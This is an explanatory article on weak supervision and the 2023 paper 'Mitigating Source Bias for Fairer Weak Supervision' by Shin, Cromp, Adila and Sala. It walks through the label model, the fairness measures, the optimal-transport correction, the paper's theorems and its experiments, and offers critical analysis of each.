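# Frederic Sala's work on source bias and fairness in weak supervision

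## How weak supervision works and how a source comes to favor one group

Weak supervision is a family of methods for training a classifier without hand-labeled training data. A developer collects several easily obtained but unreliable guesses at each example's label, and a statistical model combines them into training labels. This saves a great deal of annotation work. But if the guesses are worse for one group of people than for another, the difference passes into the training labels, and the developer has no correct labels that would reveal it.

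Frederic Sala studies weak supervision at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where he is an assistant professor and leads the Sprocket Lab. The announcement of his talk *Data at the AI Frontier* also lists him as chief scientist of the company Snorkel AI. In a 2023 paper at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, *Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision*, Changho Shin, Sonia Cromp, Dyah Adila and Sala showed how a source's guesses can be accurate for one group and close to chance for another, and proposed a correction.

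### From votes to a trained model

The guesses come from sources, or labeling functions. A labeling function takes an example and votes +1 or −1 on its label. It can be a one-line rule, a word list, a database lookup or a model trained for another purpose. Shin and colleagues wrote nine rules to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. One votes yes if the person has a university degree, another if the person is married. The degree rule is right 74% of the time and the marriage rule 70%.

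A label model then has to work out how far to trust each source, without a single correct label. What makes this possible is that accurate sources agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones do. Daniel Fu, Mayee Chen, Sala and others published a simple version of the calculation in 2020. Put each source's accuracy on a scale where a coin flip scores 0 and perfection scores 1, so that accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% become 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. If the sources err independently of each other, then the average product of two sources' votes equals the product of their scores: 0.48 for the first and second source, 0.32 for the first and third, 0.24 for the second and third. The developer can observe those three averages. And 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, whose square root is 0.8, the score of the first source. (The square root leaves the sign open, so the method also needs an assumption that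 sources mostly beat chance.)

The label model uses these accuracies to weigh the votes. Suppose the 90% source votes yes, the 80% and 70% sources vote no, and both labels are equally common. A majority vote would give no. The label model compares the probability of that pattern under each label, 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 for yes and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 for no, and calculates a 49% chance of yes. That estimate is the example's pseudolabel. The developer then trains an ordinary classifier, the end model, on the pseudolabels. The end model can use features that none of the rules use, and it often generalizes better than the label model.

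Shin and colleagues used the Snorkel software as their label model and logistic regression as their end model. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) describes EXPONA, a system that generates labeling functions automatically but still uses Snorkel to combine their votes.

The standard label model's weakness is that it gives each source one accuracy for the whole dataset. If a source is right 95% of the time for a group that makes up 80% of the data and 50% of the time for everyone else, its overall accuracy is 86%. Even a label model that learns this figure perfectly will give the source slightly too little weight for the large group and far too much for the small group, where its labels are no better than coin flips.

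Salimi, Howe and Suciu (2019), in *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness*, had already observed that frameworks like Snorkel evaluate sources only by accuracy. In one paragraph of a list of research opportunities, they called for techniques to detect biased labeling sources and combine their votes fairly, but they offered no method. Shin and colleagues describe their 2023 paper as the first study of fairness in weak supervision. That seems right for a worked-out model, theorems and experiments on labeling functions, but less clearly so if crowd workers count as weak sources, as they do in the paper's appendix. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, point to an earlier method that Li, Sun and Wang published in 2020. It estimates a separate bias for each annotator in each group and corrects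 the combined labels until the groups receive positive labels at similar rates.

### Two fairness gaps and F1

Shin and colleagues measure fairness in two ways. The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the share of people who get a positive prediction. The equal opportunity gap is the same difference, computed only among people whose true label is positive.

In a hypothetical example, a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 40 in each group would repay. The lender's model approves 38 applicants from the first group, 36 of whom would repay, and 22 from the second, 16 of whom would repay. The demographic parity gap is 0.38 − 0.22 = 0.16. The equal opportunity gap, which counts only applicants who would repay, is much larger at 36/40 − 16/40 = 0.50.

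A model that approves nobody has a gap of zero on both fairness measures, so the gaps mean little without a measure of how well the model does its job. Accuracy is a poor measure when positives are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 online comments are toxic and a filter flags ten comments, five of them correctly. The filter is 90% accurate even though it misses 95 of the 100 toxic comments. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged comments that are toxic, here 0.50) and recall (the share of toxic comments that the filter flags, here 0.05), is about 0.09.

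A demographic parity gap does not by itself show where unfairness lies, and even an accurate classifier can have one. Salimi and colleagues cite 1973 admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where men had a higher admission rate than women. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants, and within departments the figures slightly favored women. In the Adult census dataset, which Shin and colleagues use, about 30% of men and 11% of women have a high income. A classifier that made no mistakes on this data would therefore have a demographic parity gap of 0.19 but an equal opportunity gap of zero.

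### Accuracy that falls with distance

Why would a source serve one group better? Shin and colleagues propose a geometric answer. Each source has a center, a point in the space of features where it is most accurate. The further an example lies from that center, the closer the source comes to guessing. If d is the distance from the center and θ is a number that sets how good the source is at its best, then

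probability of a correct vote = sigmoid(2θ / (1 + d)),

where the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−u), turns any number u into a probability and turns zero into one half. For θ = 1.5 the source is right about 95% of the time at its center. At distance 1 it is right 82% of the time, at distance 4 it is down to 65%, and at distance 9 to 57%. Most of the damage happens early.

The formula replaces the single accuracy of the standard label model with one that varies smoothly over the feature space. An earlier model by Mayee Chen, Sala and others also let accuracy vary, by dividing the feature space into regions and learning a separate model for each, but it did not account for groups. The 2023 model adds groups through a transformation. Each person starts as a point in a hidden space, drawn from the same distribution regardless of group, and the true label depends on that point. The sources receive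 only the version of the point produced by a group-specific transformation, which leaves one group's points unchanged and moves the other's, possibly far from where the source works well.

The paper's example is a bank that reviews loans with a rule based on credit scores. Immigrants have typically had less time to build up a credit history, so an immigrant and a non-immigrant who are equally likely to repay have different scores. A threshold that sorts non-immigrants accurately may therefore sort immigrants badly.

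This example illustrates well how source bias arises, but the formula captures only part of it. In the formula, a source far from its center votes yes on half the people and no on the other half, but a real credit threshold rejects nearly everyone in a group whose scores drop below it. If 80% of those applicants would have repaid, the rule is right 20% of the time. Because θ is never negative, accuracy in the model never falls below one half, so the model cannot represent a source that is systematically wrong about a group rather than uninformative.

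Shin and colleagues tested the distance idea on the Adult data with their nine rules. For each rule, they tried candidate centers and kept the one where the rule was most accurate on the nearest 10% of the data. As they widened the circle around that center by 2% of the data at a time, average accuracy fell. The group with lower accuracy tended to start further from the center. The most striking case is the fifth rule, whose accuracy was between 0.9 and 1.0 in one group and between 0.6 and 0.7 in the other.

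This support is weaker than it looks. Anyone who picks a center because accuracy peaks there will usually find lower accuracy elsewhere, so some of the decline comes from the procedure. The fifth rule is also more accurate for women for a simpler reason than distance. It nearly always votes no, and "no" is more often the right answer for women. The rule votes yes only if a person has more than $5,000 in capital gains, and its published accuracy (0.80) and F1 (0.315) imply that it does so for only about 5% of people. A rule that always voted no would be right for 89% of women and 70% of men, because a smaller share of women in the data have high incomes. This accounts for most of the reported difference. The fifth rule also treats men and women almost identically, with gaps of only 0.035 in demographic parity and 0.019 in equal opportunity.

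None of this refutes the distance model, but unequal base rates would give a similar picture in the paper's clearest illustration. The model assumes that both groups start from the same hidden distribution, which rules out such a difference.

### How bad the bias can get

Theorem 4.1, the paper's first theoretical result, formalizes the claim that weak supervision can be arbitrarily unfair even when the true labels are fair. In the theorem, the well-served group stays fixed while a sequence of transformations moves the other group further and further from a source's center. The true labels do not change, since they depend only on the hidden points. If the moved group's average distance from the center grows without limit, the source's expected accuracy on that group tends to one half.

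"Arbitrarily unfair" thus means that a source's accuracy on a group can fall to chance, but no lower. Suppose one group lies at the center of the source with θ = 1.5 and the other lies infinitely far away. The source votes yes on 95% of the true positives in the first group and 50% in the second, so the equal opportunity gap is 0.45. The demographic parity gap depends on how common positives are. If 10% of each group is positive, the source votes yes on 14% of the first group and 50% of the second. If half of each group is positive, it votes yes on 50% of both, so the demographic parity gap is zero even though the source is no better than chance on the second group. In this model neither gap can exceed 0.5, however accurate the source is at its center.

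The theorem is false as stated, according to this reference's own check of the proof, not a published critique. The proof wrongly infers that if the average distance goes to infinity, the average of 1 / (1 + distance) goes to zero. A few very distant points can drive up the average distance while most points stay put. If a share 1/k of the group moves to distance k² and the rest stay at the center, the average distance is k, which grows without limit. At k = 10, a tenth of the group is at distance 100, and the source with θ = 1.5 is still right about 91% of the time. At k = 100, it is right about 95% of the time. As k grows, accuracy rises back toward its maximum, whereas under the theorem it should fall to 50%.

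The first theorem's stated condition is too weak, but this is easy to fix by also requiring the group's spread to stay within a fixed bound as its average distance from the center grows. The group as a whole must then move away, so a few distant members cannot account for the increase in the average. Shin and colleagues already use such a bound in a lemma for their second theorem, but do not impose it in the first. Their own example also satisfies it. They add the same growing amount to every feature of every person in the group, which moves everyone away from the center together. Accuracy does fall to one half in that case, so the phenomenon is real within the model.

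### Whether more sources would help

One biased source might matter little among many, because weak supervision combines independent votes and their errors may cancel out.

Shin and colleagues tested this on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from a two-dimensional bell-shaped distribution, labeled them by the sign of the first coordinate, and shifted a random half by between 10 and 50 units in each direction. They then created between 3 and 30 sources that followed their distance formula, with centers and quality drawn at random, and repeated the experiment ten times. Adding sources raised accuracy but did not improve fairness. Their correction removed the unfairness and also raised accuracy.

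In a rough calculation, a typical unmoved point lies about 4 units from a source's center and a typical shifted point more than 40. A source with θ = 1.5 is then right about 65% of the time for the unmoved point and 52% for the shifted one. A majority vote of three such sources raises these figures to 71% and 53%, and a vote of 29 raises them to 95% and 57%. Going from three sources to 29 therefore widens the accuracy gap between the groups from 18 to 38 percentage points, even though both groups benefit.

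This result follows largely from the experiment's design, though. All the centers lay within 5 units of the origin in each direction, around the unmoved group, so every new source favored the same people as the old ones. The experiment shows that adding sources with the same bias does not help. It does not test what would happen if some of the new sources had centers near the shifted group, as a developer trying to diversify would intend.

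Singer and colleagues analyze mathematically how combining human annotators' labels affects bias, and their results carry over to any sources that err independently given the true label and the group. As the number of annotators grows, the demographic parity gap of the combined labels converges exponentially fast to that of the true labels, provided that enough annotators are competent for both groups. For majority voting, if competent annotators are right at least 70% of the time and the rest can be arbitrarily inaccurate, more than 71% of the annotators must be competent. When there are few annotators and their biases favor the same group, the bound on the combined gap grows with the square root of their number. In one simulation where most annotators were competent, majority voting amplified the bias with fewer than 15 annotators, and the excess faded as the number of annotators grew.

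By that theory, even the shifted group in the 2023 test would get accurate labels with enough independent sources, since 52% is better than chance. But reaching 95% would take about 2,200 of them. Nobody writes that many independent rules for one task, so in practice the conclusion of Shin and colleagues holds whenever the available sources share a bias.

In *Fairness and Bias in Truth Discovery Algorithms*, Lazier, Thirmuruganathan and Anahideh (2023) examined two datasets that contain both real workers' individual labels and the true answers: predictions of whether 1,000 criminal defendants would reoffend, and toxicity ratings of online comments. Most workers on the first task were unfair to some degree, and being accurate did not make a worker fair. On the toxicity task, the number of unfair workers rose with accuracy. Two standard algorithms that estimate each worker's reliability, as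 a label model does, did not do substantially better than a plain majority vote.

Lazier and colleagues conclude that hiring more workers will not solve the problem, because many of the new ones will be unfair too. They infer this from how common unfair workers are, and did not vary the size of the crowd. One of their measures, the demographic parity gap, would also make a worker with no errors look unfair if the true answers differ between the groups. Their data do show that screening sources for accuracy does not replace checking how they treat each group.

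## How the correction works and what it assumes

Source bias mitigation (SBM), the correction that Shin and colleagues propose, leaves the sources alone and rewrites some of their votes. In their model, a source does badly on a group because a transformation has moved the group's members away from the region where the source is accurate. Reversing the transformation would put them back. Nobody observes the transformation, though, so SBM has to estimate the reverse by comparing the two groups' features. It takes five steps:

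1. Estimate each source's accuracy in each group, using only the votes.
2. For each source, compare the two estimates, and leave its votes unchanged unless the gap exceeds a threshold.
3. Map every member of the group with the lower accuracy to a point among the other group's members.
4. Find the real person nearest to that point and copy the source's vote on that person.
5. Give the altered votes to the usual label model and train the end model on the resulting pseudolabels.

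The direction in which SBM copies votes can differ from source to source. A rule about marriage might be more accurate for women and a rule about degrees more accurate for men. SBM would then copy the marriage rule's votes on women to men, and the degree rule's votes on men to women.

### Estimating accuracy in each group

SBM estimates sources' accuracies with the triplet method, which calculates the accuracies of three sources from how often each pair agrees. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) developed the method for whole datasets in *Fast and Three-rious*, and SBM applies it to each group separately.

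Suppose three sources have scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 in group 0, on a scale where a coin flip scores 0 and a perfect source scores 1. Their pairwise agreements are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30, which give the first source's score as √(0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30) = 0.8. Suppose also that in group 1 the first source's score drops to 0.3 while the other two stay the same. The agreements there are 0.18, 0.15 and 0.30, and the same formula gives 0.3. These scores mean the first source is right 90% of the time in group 0 and 65% in group 1.

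The assumption that sources err independently now has to hold within each group. Among people in a group with the same true label, one source's mistakes must carry no information about another's. The method also assumes that a source is as accurate on positives as on negatives. Three rules that always vote no, for example, agree perfectly, so the triplet method gives each a perfect score in both groups. If 30% of one group and 11% of the other are positive, the true scores are 0.40 and 0.78, and the method misses the gap. Some of the rules for the Adult census data come close to always voting no. One votes yes only on people from Germany, Japan, Greece or China.

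Sources also have to beat chance on average in each group, not just overall. If most of them are worse than chance in the poorly served group, the method gives their scores the wrong signs, and that group looks well served.

Weak sources are also the hardest to measure. In the error bound that Fu and colleagues prove, halving the weakest source's score multiplies the possible error by 32. This is a problem for SBM, because the group it is meant to help is the one with low scores. With more than three sources, averaging over many triplets helps a lot. When Fu and colleagues used randomly chosen triplets instead of averaging, performance dropped by 23.8 points on average.

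The threshold exists because transport introduces its own errors, which could outweigh the benefit when the gap is small. The example in Shin and colleagues' published code sets the threshold to 0.05, which on the scale used here is a difference of 2.5 percentage points in accuracy.

### Three ways to match the groups

Shin and colleagues tested three versions of the mapping. The simplest skips transport and copies the vote of the nearest member of the other group.

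Linear transport first shifts and stretches the poorly served group so that its mean and covariance match the other group's. If group 1 has mean μ₁ and covariance matrix Σ₁, and group 0 has μ₀ and Σ₀, a point x in group 1 moves to

T(x) = μ₀ + A(x − μ₁), where A = Σ₁^(−1/2) (Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₀ Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₁^(−1/2).

For two bell-shaped distributions, this is the optimal transport map, which turns the first distribution into the second with the least total squared movement.

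Sinkhorn transport uses no formula for the map. It starts from a table with a row for each member of group 1 and a column for each member of group 0. Each entry is exp(−distance/η), where η is a smoothing parameter, so close pairs get large entries. The Sinkhorn algorithm rescales rows and columns in turn until all members of a group have equal total weight. Each member of group 1 then moves to an average of group 0's members, weighted by the entries in that person's row. The paper sets η to 1, and the effect depends on the units of the features. If distances are far above 1, the result is close to one-to-one matching. If they are far below 1, the table has nearly equal entries and all of group 1 moves close to group 0's average.

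### An example with credit scores

Suppose a lender's rule votes yes on credit scores of 680 or more. Scores in group 0 follow a bell curve with mean 700 and standard deviation 50, and scores in group 1 follow one with mean 620 and standard deviation 40. With a single feature, A is just the ratio of the standard deviations, so

T(x) = 700 + (50/40)(x − 620).

An applicant from group 1 with a score of 640 is half a standard deviation above the group's mean, so the formula maps this applicant to 725, which is half a standard deviation above the mean of group 0. The nearest applicant in group 0 has a yes vote, so the group 1 applicant's vote changes from no to yes. This effectively lowers the threshold for group 1 from 680 to 604. The share of group 1 with a yes vote rises from about 7% to 66%, the same as in group 0.

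Copying from the nearest neighbor without transport would change nothing here. The group 0 applicant closest to someone with 640 also has about 640, and the rule votes no on both. The same is true of the distance model wherever the groups overlap, because two people at the same point are equally far from the source's center, so the source is equally accurate on both. Shin and colleagues suggest skipping transport when the group transformation is weak, but then there is little bias to correct. Their theory does not explain the cases where copying without transport helps on real data.

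### When the groups really differ

The main objection to SBM is that exact matching gives both groups the same share of yes votes, even if different shares would repay. This is right if the lower scores in group 1 only reflect shorter credit histories, but it overcorrects if those scores partly reflect a lower chance of repayment.

Suppose the rule is perfect for group 0, where 66% would repay, and the people in group 1 who would repay are the ones with the highest scores. If half of group 1 would repay, the correction raises accuracy in that group from 57% to 84%. If only 20% would, accuracy falls from 87% to 54%, because the lender now approves many people who will default. The correction improves accuracy only when more than about 36% of group 1 would repay. The threshold does not prevent the loss in the 20% case, because the rule's accuracy before the correction, 100% for group 0 and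 87% for group 1, is well above it.

The 2023 model rules this case out by assuming that both groups start from the same hidden distribution. The paper's datasets don't fit that assumption well. In five of the six, the share of true positives differs between the groups by 13 to 34 percentage points. In the sixth, a collection of face photographs called UTKFace, the difference is about 2.5 points.

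Shin and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that matching distributions does not by itself improve accuracy. They assume that the better-served group occupies the region where the source is accurate, and that transport moves people there while preserving their structure. Their plots of accuracy against distance mostly support the first assumption. But the plots cannot show whether people land next to counterparts with the same true label, and the accuracy of the copied votes depends on that match.

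SBM uses mathematics from a setting where the assumption is more natural. Flamary, Lounici and Ferrari (2019), in *Concentration bounds for linear Monge mapping estimation and optimal transport domain adaptation*, studied how to reuse a classifier on data whose features have changed but whose labels have not, as with sensor drift or thermal noise. A short credit history is a bit like a badly calibrated sensor, but a low income is not if it affects whether the person can repay.

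### Relation to counterfactual fairness

SBM takes its central question from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*: what would the decision have been if this person had belonged to the other group? They call a predictor Ŷ counterfactually fair if, for a person with features x in group a, the answer has the same distribution either way:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

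Here A is the group, a′ is another group, and U stands for background factors that the group does not affect. To calculate the right-hand side, an analyst infers U from what is known about the person, changes the group, and recalculates everything the group influences.

In one of their examples, an insurer charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers like red cars, and so do members of one race, who drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Changing a driver's race while holding aggressiveness fixed changes the likely color of the car, and with it the price. Pricing by color alone is therefore unfair, even though the insurer never uses race.

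This analysis needs a causal model of how group membership affects each feature, which Kusner and colleagues call a strong assumption. SBM replaces the causal model with distribution matching. Emily Black, Samuel Yeom and Matt Fredrikson had already made this substitution to test classifiers in *FlipTest* (2019). They used optimal transport to construct counterparts across groups and looked for people whose prediction differed from their counterpart's. They also compared their results with those from Kusner and colleagues' causal model.

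The substitution changes the meaning of the comparison, because SBM compares different people. Kusner and colleagues stress that their claim is about one individual, and that comparing different people who look alike is something else.

Under counterfactual fairness, even a perfect prediction can be unfair when base rates differ between groups. Suppose prejudice in hiring puts members of one group out of work and they default on loans as a result. Group membership is then a cause of default, so even a perfect prediction of default is counterfactually unfair. A lender might rightly choose to erase the difference between groups in its predictions, even if this makes them less accurate. But Shin and colleagues suggest that fairness and accuracy can improve together. This requires either that the groups' true labels be positive about equally often, or that the source be so inaccurate for one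 group that even a correction that overshoots is an improvement.

### What the recovery theorem guarantees

Theorem 4.2, the paper's second theoretical result, concerns linear transport. It bounds the difference between a source's average accuracy on group 0 and its average accuracy on the mapped points of group 1. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t) − 1/n₁,

|accuracy on group 0 − accuracy on mapped group 1| ≤ 4θC√(τ · r(Σ₁)).

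Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people in the two groups, θ is the source's quality at its center, and C is a constant the theorem leaves unspecified. The effective rank r(Σ) is the total variance divided by the variance in the widest direction, so it is larger when the data spread over many directions. The developer can pick any positive t, and a larger t gives more confidence but a looser bound. If t is smaller than both sample sizes, τ is the largest of r(Σ₀)/n₀, r(Σ₁)/n₁ and t/min(n₀, n₁).

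The bound shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as much data halves it. Shin and colleagues point out that weak supervision already needs data at this rate to learn how accurate its sources are. If C were 1, with θ = 1.5, two features of equal variance, and t = 3 for roughly 95% confidence, the bound would be about 15 percentage points with 10,000 people in each group and 1.5 with a million. With 100 people in each group, it would exceed 100 points, which is too large to be informative.

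The proof combines a limit on how fast a source's accuracy can change, at most 4θ per unit of distance, with Flamary and colleagues' existing bound on the average distance between the estimated linear map and the true one. The fast convergence rate depends on the map being linear. For optimal transport maps in general, Flamary and colleagues cite a lower bound on the error that shrinks only as n^(−1/d), where d is the number of features. With ten features, halving that bound takes 1,024 times as much data. Theorem 4.2 therefore offers no guarantee for Sinkhorn transport.

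The proof also does not cover the step in which SBM copies a neighbor's vote. It assumes that the source votes directly on the mapped point. In practice, the nearest real person may be some distance from that point, especially when there are many features, and may have a different true label. The claim that SBM needs no more data than ordinary weak supervision is therefore proved only for an idealized version of the algorithm.

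### When transport finds the wrong match

Transport undoes a group transformation only if that transformation is itself an optimal map. For the linear case, Flamary and colleagues require one distribution to be the image of the other under x ↦ Bx + c, where B is a symmetric positive definite matrix. Such a matrix stretches or shrinks space along perpendicular directions, without rotating or flipping it. The proof of Theorem 4.2 takes the optimal map to be the inverse of the group transformation, but the paper does not list this condition among its assumptions. A nonlinear transformation can leave a gap that more data cannot remove, because linear transport matches only means and covariances.

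Optimal transport can fail completely when the group transformation is a reflection. Suppose group 0 is a symmetric cloud of points in which everyone right of center is positive, and a source votes yes on everyone right of center. If the transformation flips group 1 from left to right, that group's positives end up left of center. The source is then right about everyone in group 0 and wrong about everyone in group 1. The two groups still form identical clouds, so optimal transport moves nobody and corrects nothing.

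The distance model cannot represent this failure because accuracy in that model depends only on where a point lies. Identical clouds of points therefore always have the same average accuracy. The theorem guarantees that the clouds match, but not that each person gets a suitable vote.

With one feature, the condition is that the transformation keeps everyone in the same order. For example, if recent immigrants have the lowest scores in their group but the best prospects, rank matching pairs them with the wrong people. For several features, *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) proves that optimal transport recovers the causal counterfactual in specific cases, such as when the causal map is the gradient of a convex function. *What is a good matching of probability measures?* (2025) examines other ways of matching, including ones that preserve quantiles. Its conditions concern the underlying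 causal model, which SBM users hoped to do without.

Shin and colleagues tested linear transport on artificial data that meet the condition. They drew group 0 from a round two-dimensional bell curve. For group 1, they drew from the same curve, multiplied by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and shifted the result by (−4, 5). That matrix triples distances along one diagonal and leaves distances along the other unchanged, so it involves no rotation or flip. The source votes yes when the first coordinate is at least zero. A simple calculation shows that it votes yes on half of group 0 but only about 4% of group 1, although the same share of each group is truly positive.

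They varied the sample from 100 to 10 million points and ran each setting ten times. Fairness was already perfect at 100 points, and accuracy and F1 kept improving as the sample grew. This is good evidence that the transport step works when its assumptions hold, which is all they designed the test to show. The paper describes only one source in this experiment, too few for the triplet method, so the test provides little evidence about whether SBM can identify which group needs help.

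### Practical limits

To use SBM, a developer needs to know which group each training example belongs to. SBM changes only the training labels, so the developer does not need to know the groups of the people the finished model is later used on.

Another limitation that Shin and colleagues acknowledge is that nobody can predict how fair the result will be. Methods that trade accuracy for fairness usually have a setting that controls the trade-off, but SBM has none. The researchers respond that a developer can apply such a method on top of SBM, which is reasonable, though it brings the trade-off back.

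They also acknowledge that transport introduces errors, but argue that the label model can compensate by giving less weight to any source that transport has made worse. This works if the damage is confined to a few sources. But SBM uses the same match for every source that it corrects in a given direction. If all the sources favor group 0, each person in group 1 receives a complete set of votes from a single member of group 0. Even when the match is bad, those votes agree with each other as much as before. Because the label model weights sources by their agreement, it has no basis for giving these sources less weight.

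## What the experiments show about fairness and accuracy

Shin and colleagues tested SBM on six public datasets, each divided into two groups. In the Adult census data, the groups are men and women. In Bank Marketing, the task is to predict whether a client of a Portuguese bank will subscribe to a deposit, and the groups are clients under 25 and older clients. CivilComments and HateXplain contain online comments to classify as toxic or not. CivilComments is divided by whether a comment mentions Black people, and HateXplain by whether it targets a race. CelebA and UTKFace contain face photographs to classify by gender. The groups are young and older people in CelebA, and Asian and non-Asian people in UTKFace.

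The sources are hand-written rules for the two tabular datasets, word lists for CivilComments and pretrained image models for the face images. HateXplain uses seven word lists and five pretrained toxicity classifiers, which the researchers added because the lists alone did no better than guessing. The label model and end model are the same with and without SBM, so any difference in results comes from SBM's changes to the sources' votes.

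The table shows the results without SBM and with the Sinkhorn version, the only one of SBM's three versions that improved accuracy and both fairness gaps on all six datasets. The last column is the demographic parity gap in the true labels, which is the gap a perfectly accurate classifier would have.

| Dataset | Accuracy | F1 | Parity gap | Gap in true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.717 → 0.723 | 0.587 → 0.590 | 0.475 → 0.429 | 0.195 |
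| Bank Marketing | 0.674 → 0.847 | 0.258 → 0.515 | 0.543 → 0.122 | 0.131 |
| CivilComments | 0.854 → 0.882 | 0.223 → 0.047 | 0.560 → 0.028 | 0.210 |
| HateXplain | 0.584 → 0.612 | 0.590 → 0.687 | 0.170 → 0.072 | 0.337 |
| CelebA | 0.866 → 0.872 | 0.879 → 0.885 | 0.308 → 0.306 | 0.335 |
| UTKFace | 0.791 → 0.804 | 0.791 → 0.798 | 0.172 → 0.130 | 0.025 |

The changes go in the same direction across very different datasets, which counts in SBM's favor. But several are small, and the paper gives no error bars for its real-data results. On HateXplain, accuracy rises by 2.8 percentage points, but the test set has only 1,921 comments, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.1 points.

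### Where the headline figures come from

The paper's abstract gives an accuracy improvement of up to 32% and an 82.5% smaller demographic parity gap. Both figures are relative changes and come from linear transport on Bank Marketing, where accuracy rose 21.8 percentage points, from 0.674 to 0.892, and the gap fell from 0.543 to 0.095.

This result is a poor choice for the headline. Only about 11% of the bank's clients subscribe, so a model that nearly always predicts "no" is right about 89% of the time. The linear version is close to such a model. Its F1 is 0.304, barely above the uncorrected model's 0.258, and its accuracy and F1 together imply that it finds about a fifth of the clients who subscribe, compared with about half for the uncorrected model.

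The version without transport is much better evidence. Its accuracy is slightly lower, at 0.876, but F1 more than doubles to 0.550. The parity gap falls to 0.106 and the equal opportunity gap from 0.450 to 0.064. By the same calculation, this model finds about two thirds of the subscribers, and nearly half of the clients it picks subscribe, compared with about one in six for the uncorrected model. Its F1 is also a little higher than the 0.518 of a model trained on the true labels. So SBM can make a classifier fairer and more useful, at least on this dataset, but the paper's theory does not explain this result.

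### The collapse on CivilComments

On CivilComments, SBM cuts the parity gap from 0.560 to between 0.028 and 0.048, depending on the version. F1 falls from 0.223 to 0.070 or less. Accuracy rises but stays below 0.886, the accuracy a filter would get by labeling every comment non-toxic.

The published figures imply that the uncorrected model catches about 18% of toxic comments and the corrected models catch 3 or 4%. In the test set of 133,782 comments, the number of toxic comments caught falls from roughly 2,800 to between 400 and 600, which is too few for practical use. The uncorrected model also performs poorly, partly because the end model is weak. The same logistic regression has an F1 of only 0.251 even when trained on true labels.

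Shin and colleagues attribute the drop to class imbalance, because only about a tenth of the comments are toxic. Imbalance can't be the whole explanation, since subscribers are about as rare in Bank Marketing and F1 rose there with all three versions of SBM.

A more likely cause is one source, the researchers' word list about race, which votes "toxic" on any comment that contains one of its words, such as "black", "white", "african" or "racist". Its parity gap is 0.634, while no other list has a gap above 0.055. The uncorrected end model is close to a copy of this list, with similar accuracy (0.854 against 0.847), F1 (0.223 against 0.234) and parity gap. SBM gives comments about Black people the votes that the list cast on other comments, most of which contain none of its words. This removes the unfairness, but it also removes most of the "toxic" votes that the end model was learning from.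 Some of those votes were right, since about 32% of the comments that mention Black people are toxic, compared with 11% of the rest.

### One bad rule can cause most of the gap

In both tabular datasets, one or two rules have much larger parity gaps than the rest. In Bank Marketing, one rule predicts that single people will subscribe. Most people under 25 are single, so the rule has a parity gap of 0.602, and the next largest gap among the six rules is 0.183. In Adult, the rules about marriage and family relationships have gaps of 0.447 and 0.381, and none of the other seven exceeds 0.100.

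A developer could find these rules without any true labels by counting how often each one votes yes in each group, and could then delete them. Shin and colleagues do not report how this compares with SBM. Deleting a rule is simpler than optimal transport and cannot match anyone with the wrong person, but it also discards the rule's correct votes, which SBM may well be better at keeping.

The appendix lists each source's accuracy after correction, but these figures are not evidence that SBM improves individual sources. The accuracy of the marriage rule in Adult rises from 0.699 to 0.998, which would mean that marital status almost perfectly predicts income. A classifier trained on the true labels with all the features reaches only 0.824, so the 0.998 is unlikely to measure agreement with the true labels. The end models' results do not depend on these figures.

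### When the choice of features breaks the correction

Linear transport performed badly on the Adult dataset. Accuracy fell from 0.717 to 0.560, the parity gap rose from 0.475 to 0.893, and the equal opportunity gap reached 0.980, which means the model correctly identified nearly every high earner in one group and almost none in the other.

Shin and colleagues suspect that the way the data encode categories may lead SBM to match the wrong people. Each occupation, for example, has its own column, which contains a one for people with that occupation and a zero for everyone else. Distances between rows encoded this way may not reflect how similar two people are.

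As a workaround, they wrote each row as English sentences ("She works 30 hours per week"), converted the text into numbers with BERT, a language model, and matched people on those numbers. This fixed linear transport on Adult, where the parity gap fell to 0.015 with an accuracy of 0.700 and an F1 of 0.520. The Sinkhorn version had a parity gap of 0.000 and an accuracy of 0.782.

The Sinkhorn version achieved perfect parity, but its F1 fell to 0.448, from 0.584 without SBM, and the share of high earners that the model finds dropped from more than four fifths to well under half. An equal opportunity gap of 0.178 also remained. The model predicts high incomes equally often for men and women, although they are much more common among men.

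The same workaround hurt performance on Bank Marketing. With text features, the F1 score fell from 0.550 to 0.255 for the version without transport, about the same as using no correction, and from 0.515 to 0.080 for the Sinkhorn version. The score for linear transport hardly changed.

A developer can therefore choose among three versions of SBM and at least two ways to represent a table, and the best combination differs between datasets. The failure of linear transport on Adult would be easy to spot, because a developer can compute the parity gap from predictions and group membership alone. F1 requires true labels, so the developer would need to label a small test set by hand before trusting any combination.

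### HateXplain and the image datasets

SBM's most balanced gains appear to be on HateXplain, where the Sinkhorn version improves accuracy, F1 and both fairness gaps, but the baseline is very weak. The uncorrected pipeline is right on 58% of comments, while each of the five pretrained classifiers alone is right on 62 to 65%. The seven word lists are right on only 41 to 45%, and a label model that assumes its sources are better than chance is likely to perform poorly when most of them aren't.

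Roughly 60% of the comments in HateXplain are toxic, so calling every comment toxic would give an accuracy of about 0.60 and an F1 of about 0.75, with no gap on either fairness measure. The Sinkhorn version has a slightly higher accuracy (0.612) but a lower F1 (0.687). It improves on the pipeline it started from, which was not worth using.

The paper also contradicts itself about linear transport on HateXplain. The main results give an accuracy of 0.670 and an F1 of 0.606, but the appendix swaps the two numbers. The appendix is probably right, because its results for linear transport combined with other fairness methods all have accuracies of 0.60 or less and F1 scores above 0.61. If the main results are right instead, 0.670 is the best accuracy that any version of SBM achieves on this dataset.

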